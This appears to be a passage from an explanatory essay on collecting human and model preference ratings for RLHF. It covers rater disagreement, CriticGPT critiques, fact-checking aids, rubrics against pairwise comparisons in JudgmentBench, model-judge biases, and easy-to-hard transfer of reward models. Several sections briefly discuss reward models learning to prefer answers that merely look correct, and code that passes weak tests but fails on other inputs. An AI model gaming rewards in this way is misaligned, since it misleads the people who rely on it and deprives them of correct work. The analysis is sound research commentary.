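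Knowing the purpose of the ratings doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of the method, reports that its own researchers agreed on the best of four texts about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Many of the texts were very similar, and some of the choices they disagreed on may have had no right answer.

Published agreement rates can understate how much raters differed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a high kappa of 0.89, but the researchers had first kept only the three most similar ratings of each pair and dropped pairs where even those differed widely. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. Filtering may give the reward model cleaner data, but it also removes questions on which competent people disagree, so the model can't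 learn from the data that those questions are open.

Experts also change their scores over time. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine specialists in language technology and IT who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. About three months later, some of them scored a set of proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The reported percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores. A one-point change also matters less than a reversed preference.

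The same study tested whether experts could pass on their judgement by describing how they scored. The researchers edited a small Llama model to imitate each expert, using a few scored examples and information about the expert's background. When the researchers added the expert's own description of the scoring, the model matched the expert less often in seven of nine cases. The experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words, or they may have made up tidy reasons, since they described their criteria only after scoring. The result could also be due to the editing method, since the researchers tested only one method on one model.

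Business proposals have no single correct answer, so these results don't carry over to questions that do, such as the right drug dose or whether a line of code works. They do apply to much of what people ask specialists, such as whether a treatment is worth its side effects or whether a contract is too risky. On such questions, one expert's verdict is closer to a sample of professional opinion than to a fact. A developer who collects several opinions can see how far they differ, but a reward model that gives each answer a single score can't convey that disagreement to the chat model.

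Experts may also want something different from an answer than its reader does. A cardiologist may prefer the version with exact terms and every exception, while a worried patient needs to know whether to call an ambulance. The cardiologist can check whether a simpler version is true, but the patient is a better judge of whether it is clear. Experts are also less reliable outside their own field, as their scores on GPQA questions from other fields show. If someone asks whether they can go diving while taking a heart drug and whether their insurance would cover an accident, a single specialist may not be able to check the whole answer.

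### Choosing whom to ask

When raters know different things, a developer has to decide who should judge which pair. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, put this into mathematical form. They gave each rater a level of expertise k that varies with the pair being judged, and assumed that

P(rater prefers answer 1) = σ(k × (r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the true values of the answers. If the better answer is worth one point more, a rater with k = 3 picks it 95% of the time, one with k = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and one with k = 0 tosses a coin. The developer can't observe k, and has to work out whom to trust on which question.

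The researchers tested the idea with four simulated raters and two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk. In the walking task, the learner scored 259 when a random rater judged each pair and 890 when the rater who knew most about that pair did. In the balancing task, the scores were 396 and 756, but they varied so much over the five runs that the difference is less certain.

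These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, because the program that chose the rater had access to every rater's true expertise. The tasks are also very different from writing answers. No rater is reliable on pairs that fall between specialities, so Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such pairs by comparing similar attempts. This helped a little in the walking task but lowered the score in the other, perhaps because very similar attempts teach the learner little. Combining this rule with a preference for pairs on which the reward models disagreed worked slightly better in both tasks than using disagreement alone. For a chat model, the equivalent would be to show a chemist two answers that differ in their chemistry but not in their legal advice.

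The formula overestimates how well raters without expertise perform. In the researchers' set-up, k is never negative, so a rater can do no worse than choose at random. In practice, people can do worse than chance when a wrong answer is polished.

The same problem affects methods that estimate expertise from the ratings themselves. *REALM* (2026) learns a reliability score e for each rater while it trains the model, without any outside information about who is good. It treats every label as a mixture of what the model itself would predict and a random guess:

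P(label) = e × model's probability for the label + (1 − e) × 1/number of possible labels

Suppose one expert rates answers carefully alongside two raters who choose at random. The random labels follow no pattern, so the model learns to rely on the expert, even though the other two give most of the labels. But if the other two don't choose at random and are both swayed by polished writing, they repeatedly agree with each other. The model can then predict their labels well, and the expert's labels look like guesses.

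To avoid this, a developer needs information from outside the ratings, such as a set of test pairs for which specialists have already established the right answer. If raters have to name the error as well as choose an answer, the developer can directly estimate how many find it in each field. The test has to be fairly large. If 30 of 100 independent responses name the error, the true share could plausibly be from 21% to 39%, so the developer couldn't be sure whether lay raters fell short of the three in eight (37.5%) needed against a persuasive wrong answer.

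## Can tools, rubrics or other models stand in for expert raters?

A developer can raise the share of raters who find an error by hiring experts. It can also point out possible errors to its existing raters, ask an expert to write down what to look for, or have another model judge the answers. A reward model trained on easy questions might also score hard ones correctly. These alternatives all save expert time, though most still need some.

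### Critiques that point to the flaw

Checking a reported flaw is often easier than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used this difference to help people judge summaries of stories and articles. They trained OpenAI models on human-written critiques. Raters who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. Critiques can also reveal omissions, which raters rarely notice by themselves. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the setting is a video game.

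The raters used about as many of the model's critiques as unaided raters found flaws. They added only about half as many flaws of their own as they would have without help, so flaws that the model missed may have received less attention. Saunders and colleagues also found no clear sign that larger models were closing the gap between how well they could detect that an answer was flawed and how well they could name the flaw. This suggests that the models' critiques left out relevant knowledge that the models had.

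In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to ChatGPT's training data. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and described each one, then rated critiques of the altered programs. Because they already knew of at least one bug in each program, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. The researchers used RLHF with these ratings to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family.

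CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent around 50 minutes on each review. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some programming libraries.

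CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques produced much more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own reviews. They often deleted its comments but less often added any.

False criticisms can cancel the benefit of a critique. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a more polished wrong one, and 70% of those who miss the error prefer the wrong answer. If critiques raise the share of raters who find the error from 20% to 40%, the correct answer's share of comparisons rises from 44% to 58%. But if a false criticism also turns one rater in five against the correct answer, that share falls to 46%. After ideal training at β = 0.1, a model that started out giving each answer half the time would give the correct one about 19% of the time, compared with 96% without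 the false criticism.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two percentages may not be based on comparable answers, and some reviewers may have believed a false criticism. The researchers didn't train a chat model on the improved ratings, so it's unknown from this study whether doing so would have improved the model's answers.

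### Evidence without a verdict

A rater can check a reported bug by running the program, but a criticism such as "this dose is too high for people with kidney disease" may be as hard to check as the original answer. In that case, showing raters the sources and letting them draw their own conclusions may help.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking model and tested it on 1,918 sentences from Google Gemini's answers. The model splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence and gives a verdict. Its verdicts matched careful human reference labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowd workers and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. The model judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers used the share of verdicts that agreed as the measure of its confidence.

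On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the crowd's majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the crowd's answers for those sentences and the model's for the rest brought overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the model's output for the low-confidence sentences. Compared with unaided raters, those who saw the model's reasoning and verdict did better when the verdict was right but worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the model's hidden verdict was right, against 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters. Taking a majority vote among raters with this evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

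Practice may explain part of that last gain. The raters who saw the evidence worked after the unaided raters whose votes gave 89.3%, and many of them could have taken part before. In a still later round, unaided individuals reached 82.7%, and combining their majority votes with the model's verdicts gave 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing the model's verdict, reasoning and confidence made raters worse. A tool that helps new raters may therefore make experienced ones worse, and Jain and colleagues conclude that developers must keep adapting it.

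### What agreement between people and models measures

Companies that forbid raters to use a chatbot privately can still give them approved tools. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Skywork AI did this for a dataset of preference comparisons. The annotators, fewer than 20 in all, could use search engines and leading chat models but remained responsible for the verdict. They had to use search when checking facts.

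The tools appear to have improved the data. A reward model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks before the team added new comparisons. Adding them raised the average to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, 72.1 when they also had model-written guidance for each pair, and 74.2 when they followed the full procedure with tools.

The team also relabelled comparisons from its human-verified set in four ways and counted how often the new labels matched the old ones:

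| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models and people | 87% | 77% |
| Models and people, with similar labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures measure consistency with the team's earlier labels, which annotators had produced with the help of models and search. They don't measure accuracy, because nobody checked the labels against an outside expert or answer key. The combined methods have an advantage because they resemble the way annotators produced the original labels. A model could also learn the team's habits, along with its good judgement, from examples the team labelled. And annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which answer was better, so the table provides little evidence about the most difficult cases.

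A separate test gives better evidence that the human work mattered. Over eight rounds, Liu and colleagues filtered the data either with models alone or with their full procedure, which includes human guidance, and trained a reward model after each round. The final benchmark average was 74.2 with models alone and 79.0 with human guidance. When they also reversed the labels that the process had marked as wrong, the averages were 74.5 and 83.0. But the annotators weren't specialists in every subject they labelled. Liu and colleagues write that, without paying for experts, using models with tools was the only practical option for pairs that only a domain expert could judge.

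### Criteria that a specialist writes once

A lay rater may not know that a good answer about lichens should mention the disputed role of yeasts, but can easily check for it if a specialist has put it in a rubric. Another model can also make this check, and can apply the same rubric to every answer the chat model generates during training.

Lawyers spend much less time if they only write the rubrics and a model does the scoring. Suppose a training run produces 100 answers to each of 1,000 legal questions. At just under five minutes per answer, lawyers would need about 7,900 hours to score them all with rubrics. Writing a rubric for each question would take them 2,000 hours, at two hours per rubric.

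Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way in medicine and science. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting models did better than models trained on a judge's direct overall scores or on its comparisons with a reference answer. Much of this work assumes that a model can derive a rubric from a reference answer about as well as an expert could write one. That assumption is more plausible when a question has a settled answer than when competent lawyers disagree about it. Even in medicine, physicians' revisions of model-drafted rubrics improved most of the scores in *ClinAlign*.

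*JudgmentBench* compares rubrics with pairwise choices on the same legal work. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 tasks typical of large law firms and told it to make each answer "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with a rubric written by legal experts or compared them two at a time.

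| Measure | Expert-written rubrics | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgements that favoured the higher intended quality | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Pairwise comparisons separated the quality levels better and took less than half the time. The rank correlation is 1 when all three levels come out in the intended order, and averages zero if the order is random. The correlation differs so much between the methods because it pools many judgements, about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If lawyers judge independently and each is right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time, compared with only about 64% if each lawyer is right 54.2% of the time.

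The rubrics failed mostly because, on about three quarters of individual criteria, answers of different quality earned the same points. A lawyer may recognise a persuasive argument or good strategic judgement without being able to list its features in advance. These particular rubrics may also have been a poor match for the qualities the researchers varied.

Length complicates the result, because the better answers also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated 300 comparisons using new versions of the weaker answers that reversed which answer was longer. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share from the main result would leave a win rate of about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. But the rubric scores may also have risen with length, and a legal answer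 that covers more exceptions is longer for good reason. The study shows that comparisons tracked the intended levels better than rubrics did, but it is much weaker evidence that they tracked legal quality better.

Unlike comparisons, rubrics also show a developer which criterion an answer failed, so a specialist can inspect and correct the standard. The researchers suggest using rubrics to inform comparisons, which might keep some of the advantages of both. Two of the paper's three institutions have an interest in such data. Harvey, which sells legal AI, supplied the tasks, and Snorkel AI recruited most of the lawyers. Researchers at the third, Stanford, led the work.

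### Judgements by another model

A developer can also leave the whole comparison to a model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic gave a model written principles and asked it which of two answers fitted a principle better. They then trained a preference model on those choices for harmlessness and on human comparisons for helpfulness. This is Coyne's "extension" with a model in the rater's place, applying principles that people supplied.

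Model judges do well at some tasks. The fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built was more accurate than their crowd workers. Liu and colleagues combined the verdicts of all the models in their labelling process and compared them with their main 8-billion-parameter reward model. The combined verdicts were more accurate on pairs with a known right answer (89.6% against 83.4%) but slightly less accurate at predicting votes on Chatbot Arena (75.7% against 77.3%). Model judges may therefore be better substitutes for raters who check correctness than for raters who report what people like.

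Specialist labelling has been harder for models. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave six models the guidelines that experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. The four models without built-in reasoning matched the experts' agreed labels on 64% to 69% of items on average. On the two legal datasets, the best scores were 86.5% and 47%, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another in the same field.

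Asking these four models to reason step by step lowered their average scores slightly. The two models with built-in reasoning were rarely better by a statistically reliable margin. When three models discussed their labels, accuracy rose, but they sometimes failed to settle on a correct label that one of them had proposed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether it was right or wrong. All these models are now old. Tseng and colleagues didn't measure how often a single expert would match the agreed label, so the figures don't show how far the models fell short of an individual expert.

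GPT-5.4, a newer model, still differed from lawyers when it judged the same legal tasks in *JudgmentBench*. Its order for the three quality levels had an average correlation of only 0.375 with the lawyers' order when both made comparisons, and 0.200 with rubrics. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.611 with comparisons, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily judge more like an expert.

The judging model may have picked up raters' liking for length, polish or agreement in its own post-training, and may apply it more consistently than people do. Suppose that 60% of people prefer an answer with a list, but a model judge picks the list 95% of the time. A reward model trained on people's choices would learn a reward gap of about 0.4 between the two answers, while one trained on the judge's choices would learn a gap of about 2.9. If a chat model started out using lists in half its answers,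 ideal training at β = 1 would raise that share to 60% with the first reward model and 95% with the second. A lower KL penalty would raise it further in both cases.

A panel of models helps only where their biases differ. Models from different companies may have learned from similar ratings, or from one another's answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who judged independently. Written principles, such as an instruction to ignore length, can counteract a bias only if someone has noticed it.

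### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers might not need ratings of answers to the hardest questions if a reward model can learn what counts as correct from easier ones. This fits the evidence that ratings mostly bring out knowledge a model already has. Raters would only have to show the reward model which property to score, and it could then use its own knowledge to find that property in answers they couldn't judge.

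Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. They also point out that labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes, so easy data can be the better purchase. They tested models that answer questions, not reward models.

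In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on mathematics problems from the three easier levels of a five-level collection, then used them to score solutions to problems from the two harder levels. Using the scores improved the answers, both when the researchers picked the best of many solutions and when they used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

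Hard mathematics problems often require more steps of a familiar kind, which favours this sort of transfer. But longer solutions give a reward model more chances to make a mistake. One that judges each step correctly 98% of the time gets every step right in 82% of ten-step solutions but only 36% of 50-step ones. Specialist questions can also be hard because they depend on knowing a particular fact. The reasoning about a drug interaction may be short, but someone has to know that the interaction exists.

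It is also unclear whether a reward model trained on easy examples has learned to prefer correct answers or answers that look correct to a rater. The two rules lead to different choices only on questions where raters are wrong, and the easy training data contains few of those. To find out which rule the model follows, researchers can compare its scores with known answers in mathematics, but in a field without an answer key they need experts.

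Later results are mixed. The Skywork reward models were trained on data labelled partly by non-specialists, yet seven of the eight chose better answers to GPQA's difficult science questions as the number of candidates grew. But models with search tools had labelled much of that data, so the result doesn't show how much of this ability carried over from human judgement. CriticGPT learned mostly from bugs in code but also found problems in other kinds of answer. The specially trained reward models in *LegalRewardBench*, however, still often picked the worse of two legal answers.

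### Where an automatic check is enough

A verifiable reward avoids these problems when a program can check whether a solution is correct, as it can in much of mathematics and code. Nobody has to read the thousands of solutions the model tries, and a persuasive explanation doesn't increase the reward.

People still have to write the problem, confirm the answer and design the tests. A final number can be right even though the reasoning is wrong, and a program can pass weak tests but fail on other inputs, as happened in the study by Wen and colleagues. A formal proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in its language, but someone must still check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Tests also don't show whether another programmer can easily read and maintain the code.

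Most open-ended answers have no such test. Liu and colleagues note that simple rules often can't capture complex human preferences. Measurable outcomes don't solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues explain that a strong legal brief can lose because the facts are bad or the judge has particular preferences, while a weak one can win because the law clearly favours its side. Training on case outcomes would therefore partly reward briefs for having an easier case.

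A program can check parts of an open-ended answer, such as whether a citation exists, whether a summary stays under 200 words or whether the figures in a table add up. Deciding whether the citation supports the argument, or whether the summary leaves out the most important point, needs another kind of judgement.

### Which substitute suits which judgement

The choice of substitute depends on what makes the judgement difficult. A tool can supply information the rater lacks, and an expert can write a rubric for a rater who doesn't know what to look for. Tools and rubrics don't help much when the difficulty is in weighing considerations against each other.

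| What someone has to judge | Most suitable substitute | What an expert still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that good sources settle | A model with search, and people with evidence for doubtful cases | Resolve conflicts between sources |
| A final answer in mathematics | Automatic check | Confirm the answer key |
| A fault in a short program | Tests, and critiques that a programmer confirms | Design tests that expose likely faults |
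| Completeness of a specialist answer | Rubric applied by a model | Write the criteria and update them |
| Overall quality of professional work | None with strong evidence behind it | Compare the answers |
| Tone and clarity | Lay raters or a model with a written guide | Check that simpler wording hasn't changed the meaning |

The table is a judgement based on scattered evidence, since no study has tested all these methods on the same questions. The entry on professional work is the least certain, because *JudgmentBench* covers only law and its lawyers may have partly rewarded answers for being long.

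Testing the substitute also requires experts. At the pace in *JudgmentBench*, lawyers would need about 32 hours to make 1,000 pairwise comparisons. If the judgements were independent, they would be enough to estimate a model judge's rate of agreement with the lawyers to within about three percentage points. But a lawyer who spends two minutes on a pair may prefer the longer answer for the same reason the model does. A useful test would therefore need pairs in which length and polish don't favour the better answer, and enough time for the expert to name the error.
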